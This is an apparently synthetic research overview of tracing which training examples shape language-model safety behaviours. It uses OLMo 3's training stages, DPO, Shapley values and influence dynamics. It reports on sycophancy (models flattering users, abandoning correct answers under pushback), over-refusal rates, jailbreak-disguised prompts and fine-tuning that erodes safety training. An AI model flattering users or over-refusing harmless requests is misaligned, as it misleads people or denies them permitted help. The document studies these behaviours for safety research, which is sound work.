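# Tracing which training examples shape a language model's safety behavior when their influence changes during training

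## What is traced: training stages, safety behaviors and attribution scores

Training data attribution tries to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of the trained model. For a language model, the behavior might be refusing to explain how to make a weapon, and the examples might be any of several billion documents, demonstrations and comparisons used in training. An attribution method gives each example a number, called its attribution score, for one behavior at a time. The related field of data valuation instead estimates each example's value to the model's overall performance.

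If a model begins to comply with dangerous requests after an update, its developers would like to find and correct the data responsible without losing the update's other improvements. This is hard partly because developers train a language model in several stages, each with its own data and objective, and later stages can strengthen or erase the effect of an early example.

### The training of OLMo 3

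OLMo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The models have either 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for every training stage. The amounts below are for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers directly instead of first writing out its reasoning. A token is a word or a piece of one.

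| Training stage | Data | Amount | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code, mathematics | 5.9 trillion tokens | Predict the next token |
| Mid-training | Selected web text, synthetic mathematics and code, question-answer pairs, instructions, reasoning traces | 100 billion tokens | Predict the next token |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with mid-training data | 50 billion tokens | Predict the next token |
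| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with answers | 2.15 million prompts | Imitate the answer |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Preference pairs: a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer | 259,922 pairs | Favor the chosen answer over the rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with an automatic way to score answers | 171,950 prompts | Produce answers that score higher |

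The stages overlap more than the table shows. The mid-training mix already contains about 6 billion tokens of instruction data, so the model can start to learn a certain way of answering before SFT. The Instruct model's SFT also starts from the SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) of its reasoning sibling, OLMo 3 Think, which had already trained on 2.27 million examples, about 90,000 of them with safety prompts. A search for the source of a refusal that covers only the Instruct SFT data will therefore miss the Think SFT data.

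Data the developers collected for safety makes up about 5% of the Instruct SFT prompts and 10% of the preference pairs. The reinforcement learning mix has no safety category, though some of its general chat prompts may involve harmful requests.

For many of the preference pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, on the theory that the contrast between two answers matters more than the quality of either. In those pairs, "chosen" means that the larger model wrote the answer, not that the answer was safer. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged four answers per prompt, and the developers kept the best and the worst.

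In reinforcement learning, each training example combines a prompt that exists before training with an answer that the model writes during training. The model writes a group of eight answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. A program or a judge model scores them, and the update favors answers that score above the group's average.

### Safety behaviors as rates

To trace a safety behavior, researchers must be able to measure it before and after a change in the training data. One measure is the refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts that the model declines to answer. Another is the harmful completion rate, the share of those prompts for which the model's output is harmful. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce something evasive or useless.

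Ettinger and colleagues count refusals on WildJailbreak, which has 2,000 harmful prompts disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and safe outputs on HarmBench, which has 320 harmful prompts. A classifier called WildGuard labels the responses in both cases.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, typically ones with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gives an explicit formula:

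$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{full refusals} + \text{partial refusals}}{\text{number of safe prompts}}$$

A model's over-refusal rate depends on whether researchers count partial refusals. In the widely used test from *XSTest* (2023), one version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its rate was either 38% or nearly 60%. A newer benchmark in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) marks the words likely to set off a refusal in each of its 580 prompts, which would let researchers trace one trigger at a time.

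Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, is harder to pin down. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measure it with three published benchmarks:

- SycEval gives the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer after the user pushes back.
- The Perez suite gives the rate at which a model sides with an opinion the user has just stated.
- ELEPHANT covers social sycophancy in advice: how often a model validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

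Between the base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the sycophancy rate fell from 78.4% to 60.5% on SycEval but rose from 52.9% to 83.9% on ELEPHANT. The comparison is rough because base models answer in a less orderly way and need different prompts. Still, a researcher tracing "sycophancy" through SFT would be looking for opposite effects depending on the benchmark.

Averages hide changes in the same way. The Instruct 7B model's average over six safety benchmarks was 89.5 after SFT and 89.9 after DPO, so tracing the average would leave almost no change to explain. But between those stages, refusals of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts fell from 80.9% to 72.5%, and safe outputs on HarmBench rose from 87.7% to 94.3%.

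### Loss, gradient, Hessian and the DPO loss

Most attribution methods rest on three quantities. The loss measures how badly the model fits an example. For an answer to imitate, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. In the notation of Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over $N$ examples small:

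$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

The gradient of an example's loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. It shows which small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and a training step moves the other way:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta) = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_D}\right)$$

The Hessian describes curvature, that is, how the slopes themselves change as the parameters move:

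$$H_{jk} = \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \theta_j\, \partial \theta_k}$$

The curvature of the average loss affects how far a single example can shift the parameters. An example can shift them a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but very little where it curves steeply, because even a small shift there raises the average loss on the rest of the data. The Hessian, the matrix that describes this curvature, has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a 7-billion-parameter model, so every method that needs it uses an approximation.

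Preference pairs need a different loss, because the model should learn a comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this one, written here for a single pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

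Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is an answer's probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. OLMo 3 uses a variant that divides each logarithm by its answer's length in tokens and sets $\beta$ to 5.

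The margin is the expression inside the large brackets. At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is zero and every pair has the same loss, about 0.69. Each pair's gradient has a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which starts at 0.5. The weight drops to 0.12 once the model has learned a pair to a margin of 2, but it is 0.73 for a pair that the model still orders wrongly, with a margin of −1. A pair's weight therefore depends on what the model has already learned when it trains on that pair, which is one reason why influence changes during training.

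These quantities also differ from the rates that people care about. A refusal rate is the share of generated responses that a classifier labels as refusals, and it has no usable gradient. Gradient-based methods therefore trace a smooth proxy, such as the log-probability of a refusal, but the refusal rate may not change with it.

### Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values

The most direct meaning of "this example contributed" is counterfactual: delete the example, train again and see what changes. If $f$ is the measured behavior and $\theta(D)$ the parameters after training on dataset $D$, the leave-one-out effect of example $z$ is

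$$f\big(\theta(D \setminus \{z\})\big) - f\big(\theta(D)\big)$$

A negative value means that the example had been raising the behavior.

Duplicates show the weakness of this definition. Suppose a dataset has only three examples. A and B are copies of the same refusal demonstration, and C is a different one. A model trained on none of them refuses 0% of harmful test prompts. Training on either copy alone raises the rate to 60%, and adding the second copy has no further effect. Adding C raises the rate by 20 points regardless of which other examples are included, so the full dataset gives 80%.

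| Example | Fall in refusal rate when it alone is removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A (duplicate of B) | 0 points | 30 points |
| B (duplicate of A) | 0 points | 30 points |
| C | 20 points | 20 points |

Leave-one-out gives no credit to the demonstration that did most of the work, because each copy covers for the other. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoids this. It adds the examples one by one in every possible order and averages what each adds on arrival. A adds 60 points in the half of the orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other half, hence 30. In general, with $v(S)$ for the behavior after training on a subset $S$ of the $N$ examples,

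$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The Shapley values add up to the full 80 points, which leave-one-out effects generally do not. But a Shapley value divides credit and does not predict the effect of deleting data. For example, A's value is 30 even though deleting A has no effect.

Neither quantity is affordable to compute at scale. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The preference stage took up to about 18 hours on 64 processors, or around $2,300. Repeating that stage once for each of its 200,000 pairs would cost about $460 million, well over a hundred times as much as training the full model. Removing a pretraining document means restarting training from scratch, so doing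 this for each of the 3.9 billion documents would cost about ten thousand trillion dollars. Exact Shapley values would cost even more because they require a training run for every possible subset of the training data.

Retraining once per example would not be enough, even with the money to do it. Two runs on identical data differ if the examples come in a different random order, and that difference is probably larger than the effect of one pair in 200,000. Bae and colleagues therefore define the target as an average over this randomness, and they test attribution methods by retraining without whole groups of examples.

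### Resemblance, contribution and removal

People who ask where a behavior came from may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

Text search or a comparison of the model's internal activations can identify training examples that resemble the behavior. Yang and colleagues score datasets by how strongly they activate a direction in the model that represents sycophancy, but they call a high score suggestive, not causally definitive. Similarly, Bae and colleagues say it is unclear how a method's success on tests of retrieving the training text behind a fact relates to predicting the effects of retraining.

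Preference pairs that resemble a behavior can train the model against it. For example, a search for refusals will find a pair whose rejected answer is a refusal, but training on that pair pushes the model away from refusing. Ai2 (2026) describes a case like this, in which the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of a rise in harmful compliance to pairs whose chosen answer encouraged complying and whose rejected answer discouraged it.

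Which examples changed the behavior in the actual training run? They need not resemble the behavior. In the toy dataset, they include A and B, which together account for 60 of the 80 points.

Finding which removals would undo a behavior requires testing sets of examples. Removing A or its copy B alone does nothing, but removing both takes away 60 points. In a real dataset, copies are rarely exact and may appear in different training stages, so a list of the highest-scoring examples can correctly identify what influenced the model without identifying which examples to delete. The only direct evidence comes from removing the top-ranked examples, retraining the model and comparing the result with that of removing the same number of random examples.

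### What outsiders can test

Each question requires different access. A researcher needs the training data to look for resemblance. Estimating which examples changed a behavior also requires the model's parameters, and preferably checkpoints from before and after the training stage being studied. A removal test further requires the training recipe, the starting checkpoint and enough computing power to run the stage again.

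Most released models lack some of the checkpoints or data needed for tracing. Qwen 3 32B has public weights but no released base model, so nobody outside its developer can measure how it behaved before post-training. Tülu 3, another Ai2 model, has public post-training data, but it builds on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining corpus is not available, so outsiders cannot trace its behavior to specific pretraining examples. Yang and colleagues note that they needed more than the final weights both to measure behavior at each stage and to score datasets.

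Much of the evidence on tracing comes from OLMo 3 because it was released with its data, intermediate checkpoints, code and evaluation suite. Ai2, which built the model and so has an interest in the claim, points out that this let Goodfire's researchers change one component of the pipeline and compare the result with the official checkpoints. The record available to outsiders is still imperfect, since the released pretraining mix is a reconstruction of what the developers sampled during the run. A larger limitation is that OLMo 3's preference data is unusual in some ways, such as its many answers from one large and one small Qwen model. A cause found in that data may be absent from a commercial model whose data nobody outside the company can inspect.

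## Why an example's value changes during training

An attribution score is one number per example, but the effect it stands for depends on what the model has already learned and on what it trains on afterwards. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, build this into their definition of data value:

$$\Delta_f(a \mid \theta_t, w, B_t)$$

Here $f$ is the measured behavior and $a$ is a change to the data, such as deleting a document. The value of that change depends on the checkpoint $\theta_t$ where it occurs, the mixture $w$ of other training data and the amount of training $B_t$ remaining. The source is a position paper without new experiments, so the evidence for why values change has to come from elsewhere. Some of it follows directly from the loss functions.

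### Later data can repeat or overwrite a lesson

Suppose that in the toy dataset above, the model trains on A during SFT and on its copy B in a later stage. A is worth 60 points when the model trains on it but nothing by the end of training, because B would have had the same effect without A.

OLMo 3 probably learns less from a refusal demonstration in its Instruct SFT data than a base model would, because the Instruct SFT follows the Think SFT, which already included safety examples.

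Later training can overwrite an early example's effect on the parameters. Suppose an early example shifts one parameter, and the loss on the later data is lowest at the old value. With plain gradient descent, each later step moves the parameter back by a fraction of the remaining distance, equal to the learning rate times the curvature of the loss. If that fraction is 1%, about 37% of the shift remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. If the loss on the later data is instead flat in that direction, the whole shift remains. How much of an early example's effect lasts therefore depends partly on unrelated data.

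Later fine-tuning can weaken the effect of safety training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models forgot their safety training after fine-tuning on harmless data, because the data was so narrow that the models overfitted it. It also cites work in which researchers quickly restored models after malicious fine-tuning, which suggests that some effect of the earlier training remained.

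An experiment on political preferences also suggests that a model's response to new training depends on its history. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares 297 post-training checkpoints from each of three base models. In some checkpoints, the first stage had produced a clear Republican or Democratic preference, which later stages either preserved or changed. For all three base models, two interventions on the weights flipped preferences more often where later stages had changed the original preference than where they had preserved it. The experiment compares whole stages, so it gives no information about individual examples.

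### A preference pair loses force as the model learns it

In DPO, an example's force changes even if no other data interferes. Write $m$ for the margin in the DPO loss above, which is $\beta$ times the reference-adjusted gap between the two answers. The loss for the pair is then $-\log\sigma(m)$, which equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} = -\sigma(-m)$$

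The reference model is frozen and contributes no gradient, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ scales the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model's output could degenerate.

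Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, worked out how quickly the weight falls for a single pair in isolation. If the margin starts at zero and training is continuous, then after time $t$

$$m + e^{m} = 1 + \beta^2 t$$

| Margin $m$ | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Time to reach this margin ($\beta^2 t$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
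| 2 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 22.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 57.6 |

Moving the margin from 3 to 4 takes about 13 times as long as moving it from 0 to 1. The margin never stops growing, but the pair's effect on training becomes negligible.

$\beta$ determines how far the model must move before this happens. At the common setting of 0.1, a margin of 3 means that the gap in log-probability between the two answers has widened by 30. OLMo 3 sets $\beta$ to 5 but divides log-probabilities by answer length, so the gap must widen by 0.6 per token to reach the same margin. For two answers of 300 tokens each, that is 180 in total, so OLMo 3's pairs continue to influence training through a shift six times as large.

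In real training, the pairs share parameters, so an update on one pair changes the margins of others. Xu and colleagues show that most of the gradient then comes from hard pairs, which the model still orders wrongly or barely gets right. When the gradients of hard and easy pairs conflict, the easy pairs' margins can fall, which raises their weights again. In experiments with models from five families, DPO margins kept growing, as the theory predicts, but Xu and colleagues had to fit the speed of growth separately for each amount of data, so the table is a better guide to the shape of the decline than to its timing.

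Mislabeled pairs keep their force longest. Suppose that in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of otherwise similar pairs, the chosen and rejected answers are the wrong way round. The correct pairs push the margin up with a total force of $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)$, while the swapped ones push it down with $\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)$. The two balance at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 5% of the pairs swapped, $m^*$ is about 2.9. At that point a correct pair has a weight of 0.05 and a swapped pair has a weight of 0.95, 19 times as much. When Xu and colleagues swapped labels on purpose, the final log-probability gap fell from 1,041 with clean labels to 114 with 5% swapped and 64 with 20%. These gaps are around four times what the formula gives before their fitted correction, but they shrink as more labels are swapped, as the formula predicts.

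For the same reason, a few pairs that favor complying should keep a high weight when many similar pairs favor refusing, even if those few are not mistakes.

An attribution score therefore depends on when it is computed. At the start of DPO, all pairs have the same weight. At the end, a gradient-based score gives a lot of weight to pairs the model still gets wrong and little to pairs it has learned well, even if those pairs caused most of the model's earlier changes. A pair's effect on a target behavior also depends on the direction of its gradient.

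The stage before DPO also matters, because it produces the reference model. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models to write code, varying only the source of the rejected answers. One 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.7% when the rejected answers came from a model of its own size and 63.3% when they came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Cai and colleagues suspect that a model's own wrong answers are often near misses that are already likely under the reference model and offer little contrast. Consistent with this, rejected answers that were less likely under the reference model worked better for every source they tried. At least for code, then, the same rejected answer may be more or less useful depending on the SFT that came before.

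### Coarse distinctions come before fine ones

An example can also go from helpful to harmful. For instance, while a network is learning to tell animals from plants, an example about dogs also helps it with sparrows. Once the network is learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example makes its predictions about sparrows worse. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of such reversals in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* and tested it on small networks.

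They measure influence with the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted to individual checkpoints. Ordinary influence functions need the inverse of the Hessian at a minimum of the loss. Neural networks generally have no such inverse, because their loss is flat in some directions, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is not at a minimum anyway. The Bayesian version instead considers a cloud of parameter settings $\theta$ around the checkpoint $\theta^*$, with a higher probability for settings that fit the training data better:

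$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i c_i\,\ell_i(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $c_i$ is that example's weight in training (normally 1), and $\gamma$ controls how tightly the cloud surrounds the checkpoint. The influence of example $i$ on example $j$ is the change in the average loss on $j$ as $c_i$ increases. Differentiating the average gives

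$$\text{BIF}(i,j) = \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_j]}{\partial c_i} = \mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_j] - \mathbb{E}[\ell_i \ell_j] = -\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

If the losses on dog and sparrow rise and fall together across the cloud of models near the checkpoint, their covariance is positive and the influence is negative. A negative influence is helpful because it means that giving dog more weight lowers the loss on sparrow. To estimate the covariance, researchers start at the checkpoint, take many noisy training steps with an added term that pulls the model back toward the checkpoint, and record the losses along the way.

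The measure is also defined for examples the model has not yet seen. For these, it estimates the effect of introducing the example now rather than how much the example has contributed so far.

The Bayesian method's accuracy depends on the sampling. Kreer and colleagues tested how well it and EK-FAC, a leading approximation of ordinary influence functions, predict the results of retraining. The two did about equally well for a small image classifier, but the Bayesian method did worse for a fine-tuned 14-million-parameter language model.

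### Why influence should peak and change sign

Lee and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's account of statistical models whose loss has flat directions. In this theory a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples prefers the kind of solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 10, and a complex one with a loss of 0.49 and a complexity of 20. At 1,000 examples the simple solution wins, 569 to 628. At 10,000 the complex one wins, 5,084 to 5,092. The learner switches at around 9,100 examples, and Lee and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition.

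During a transition the cloud of parameters splits between two phases, $U$ and $V$, with shares $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance then has two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \underbrace{\pi_U \text{Cov}_U + \pi_V \text{Cov}_V}_{\text{within phases}} + \underbrace{\pi_U \pi_V (\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between phases}}$$

Here $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in phase $U$, and the other $\mu$ terms are defined the same way. The between-phase term is largest when the cloud is split evenly between the phases, and it is close to zero before and after the transition.

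As a made-up illustration, suppose the covariance within each phase is −0.01, so the two examples slightly hinder each other. Suppose also that moving from $U$ to $V$ lowers the loss on one by 0.5 and on the other by 0.4.

| Share of the cloud in $V$ | Within phases | Between phases | Influence (negative is helpful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.010 | 0.002 | +0.008 |
| 50% | −0.010 | 0.050 | −0.040 |
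| 99% | −0.010 | 0.002 | +0.008 |

The example is mildly harmful, then strongly helpful, then mildly harmful again. If the transition lowered one loss and raised the other, the peak would be harmful instead. The sign can also change permanently if the within-phase covariances differ between $U$ and $V$. Lee and colleagues predict the largest peaks for the examples on which the two phases differ most.

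### Dog, sparrow and pine

Their first test uses a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Earlier work by Andrew Saxe and colleagues had already solved this kind of network mathematically. Its data breaks down into separate distinctions, each with a strength $s_k$, and the network's grasp of a distinction, $g_k$, grows along an S-shaped curve:

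$$g_k(t) = \frac{s_k\, e^{2 s_k t/\tau}}{e^{2 s_k t/\tau} - 1 + s_k/g_k(0)}$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. The curve is halfway up at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2 s_k}\ln\!\left(\frac{s_k}{g_k(0)} - 1\right)$$

When the starting value is small, the network takes roughly twice as long to learn a distinction that is half as strong. The split between animals and plants involves all eight objects and is stronger than the split between mammals and birds, so the network learns it first. Dog and sparrow are on the same side of the first split but on opposite sides of the second, so dog's influence on sparrow is, as expected, helpful early and harmful later. Dog's influence on pine is harmful while the network is learning to tell animals from plants. Harmful influence peaks at the points in training when the network's internal representations of the objects branch apart.

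Lee and colleagues then removed one object at a time, retrained the model, and compared the losses on the other objects throughout training. The resulting curves resembled both the Bayesian estimates and the exact solution. The plots somewhat overstate how well the estimates agree with retraining, because they use the sampling settings that correlated best with the retraining results. But the retraining curves also change sign, and they don't depend on those settings.

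A further experiment removed dog for only 100 passes through the data, at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it around pass 3,000 hurt how well the network learned cat the most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. The critical period for sparrow came earlier, as expected if the network separates birds from mammals before it separates cats from dogs. Because dog's effects on cat have opposite signs at different times, a score that adds them up over the whole run could be close to zero.

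### Repeated phrases and brackets in Pythia

To study language models, Lee and colleagues used the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, part of a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. They grouped tokens by their role in the text and measured the average influence between groups.

One group is induction tokens, which complete a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared, "Potter" after a second "Harry" is an induction token. The helpful influence of these tokens on one another starts to grow at about step 128, peaks near step 30,000 and then declines. Earlier, separate research on Pythia found that the internal circuit for completing these patterns forms and fades at about the same times.

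Very early in training, opening brackets help the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa. This influence soon becomes harmful as the model learns to tell the two apart. The result also depends on how finely one groups the tokens. Within the curly, square and angle types, opening and closing brackets of the same type can become helpful to each other as training goes on.

These results are correlations between losses, measured in the same size of model on which the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. A separate intervention gives better evidence of causation. Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model several times with the same initialization and data order, each time multiplying the loss on induction tokens by four during a different 500-step window. Early windows delayed the skill or prevented the model from learning it stably. A window at steps 2,000 to 2,500 made little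 difference, and windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 sped up learning. The same increase in loss weight therefore hindered or helped learning depending on when it was applied, but the experiment used only one initialization, so it doesn't show how much the windows would shift in another run.

Some evidence suggests that influence changes during training in larger models too. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied 18 pretraining runs of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They define an example's influence as how much its update reduces the squared distance to the run's final parameters. Literary texts moved the models closer to their final parameters early in training, and scientific and technical texts did so later. For most of the first 70,000 steps of the 1.4-billion-parameter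 model's run, at most about 1% of sampled examples pushed the parameters away from their final values, but 8–10% did so near the end of the run, at 143,000 steps. The early figures are less reliable, because the checkpoint-based estimate had a correlation of only 0.62 with the exact quantity early in training, compared with 0.95 late in training. As Matlin and colleagues point out, an example that moves the parameters toward their final values has not necessarily contributed to any particular behavior.

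### From syntax to safety behavior

The theory behind these predictions describes a Bayesian learner that weighs many parameter settings against a growing dataset, whereas actual training follows one path with an optimizer such as Adam. Lee and colleagues identify the missing link between the two as the main theoretical gap in their work. The toy experiments show that sign changes can occur under ordinary gradient descent, but a large model's training may not divide into phases as cleanly as it does in the theory.

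The language-model results also concern brackets, word parts and repeated phrases during pretraining. Refusal plausibly develops in a similar way, though this is a guess by analogy. A model might first learn to refuse any request with alarming words and only later learn to distinguish a question about killing a computer process from one about killing a person. A demonstration of refusing a violent request would then help the model refuse other harmful requests at first and later contribute to over-refusal.

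As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of stagewise influence on post-training or safety data. *Patterning* (2026), which also draws on singular learning theory, describes how developers might reweight training data to discourage misaligned behavior, but only as a proposal. A direct test would repeat the induction experiment in post-training by giving the same refusal pairs extra weight in different windows of a DPO run and comparing the final refusal rates. The preference stage of OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model costs around $2,300, so a dozen such runs would cost less than $30,000.

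## First step: find the training stage that introduced the behavior

Scoring every example from every stage would be expensive, and most of the scores would concern data that had little to do with the behavior. A cheaper first step is to find the stage in which the behavior changed. Researchers take the checkpoint from the end of each stage, measure the target behavior $f$ on all of them and subtract neighbors:

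$$\Delta_k = f(\theta_k) - f(\theta_{k-1})$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the checkpoint after stage $k$. The differences add up to the total change from the first checkpoint to the last, and computing them requires no further training. But a difference is meaningful only if nothing except the checkpoint changed between the two measurements.

### Keeping the measurements comparable

Yang and colleagues tested every checkpoint with the same prompts, decoding settings and judge. For SycEval, they drew 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions and used the same ones for every checkpoint. They then challenged each usable first answer with eight rebuttals, at four levels of pressure ranging from a plain contradiction to an invented citation. Each level appeared once as a reply to the answer and once in a new prompt, before the question. GPT-5.4 mini judged the answers given before and after the rebuttals.

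SycEval's rate covers only the questions that a model first answered correctly, so the set of questions differs between checkpoints. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* by using 1,000 questions that every model in their study answered correctly.

Released checkpoints are also not always one stage apart. The released OLMo 3 base model already includes mid-training and long-context extension. Comparing it with the Instruct SFT checkpoint measures the combined effect of Think SFT and Instruct SFT. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, the final release is a weighted average of a preference-trained checkpoint and a long-context one. Its SycEval rate fell from 48.0% to 42.6% in that merge, but merging uses no training examples, so there are none to trace for that step.

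Skipping a checkpoint can make a stage that increased a behavior appear to have reduced it. SmolLM3's SycEval rate is 65.9% at the base checkpoint, 24.5% at the mid-training checkpoint and 53.4% at the SFT checkpoint. The rate more than doubled during SFT, but comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would suggest that SFT lowered it. The mid-training checkpoint writes out its reasoning in an unusual format, which may distort its score. Where developers release more checkpoints, researchers can also track changes within a stage. *Value Drifts* (2025) measures how much and when models' stances on contested topics shift during SFT and preference training.

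### Base models that cannot hold a conversation

A base model continues text, so when given a request for advice, it may repeat itself or invent further questions. A judge will rarely label such output sycophantic. When Yang and colleagues filtered the ELEPHANT responses for coherence, only 15–48% of the base models' responses survived, compared with over 90% for most later checkpoints. On open-ended advice questions, OLMo 3's base model validated the user in 26.4% of all responses but in 47.1% of the coherent ones, so filtering reduces the increase between base and SFT from 57.5 percentage points to 37.0. Filtering may also skew the comparison, because the surviving responses may come from easier questions.

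Forcing a short answer does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues also asked models for a one-word verdict on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On posts where the community had blamed the writer, OLMo 3's base model sided with the writer 99.7% of the time, and SmolLM3's base model did so 0.2% of the time. Neither figure measures sycophancy, because each model gave almost every post the same label.

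Two controls help separate such artifacts from a real tendency. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested base models with the chat formatting of their post-trained relatives and tested post-trained models without it. The formatting changed some details but neither created nor removed the behavior. They also excluded the OLMo 2 base model from their conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

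*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) includes a control in which the user's second turn is neutral and says only "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." OLMo 3 7B, at the end of its first pretraining stage, abandoned its earlier answer 46% of the time after this sentence. Without the control, those reversals would look like yielding to pressure. Huang and Cai therefore subtract the neutral rate from the rate under pressure, and they flag checkpoints that fail a test with known answers.

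### Three benchmarks and three model families

Yang and colleagues compared the main checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (abandoning a correct answer) | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
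| | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Perez (siding with a stated opinion) | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| ELEPHANT (social sycophancy) | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already reaches at least 92% of the preference-trained model's sycophancy score. Preference training raises the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. These results count against preference training as a general explanation for sycophancy. Many researchers favor that explanation because they think people reward answers that agree with them.

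However, the 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages because it compares scores rather than changes in score. A model that sided with users at random would score 50% on the Perez suite, which is already 54% of Tülu 3's score after preference training. DPO accounts for 7.2 points, or more than a third, of Tülu 3's 19.9-point rise from base to preference-trained model.

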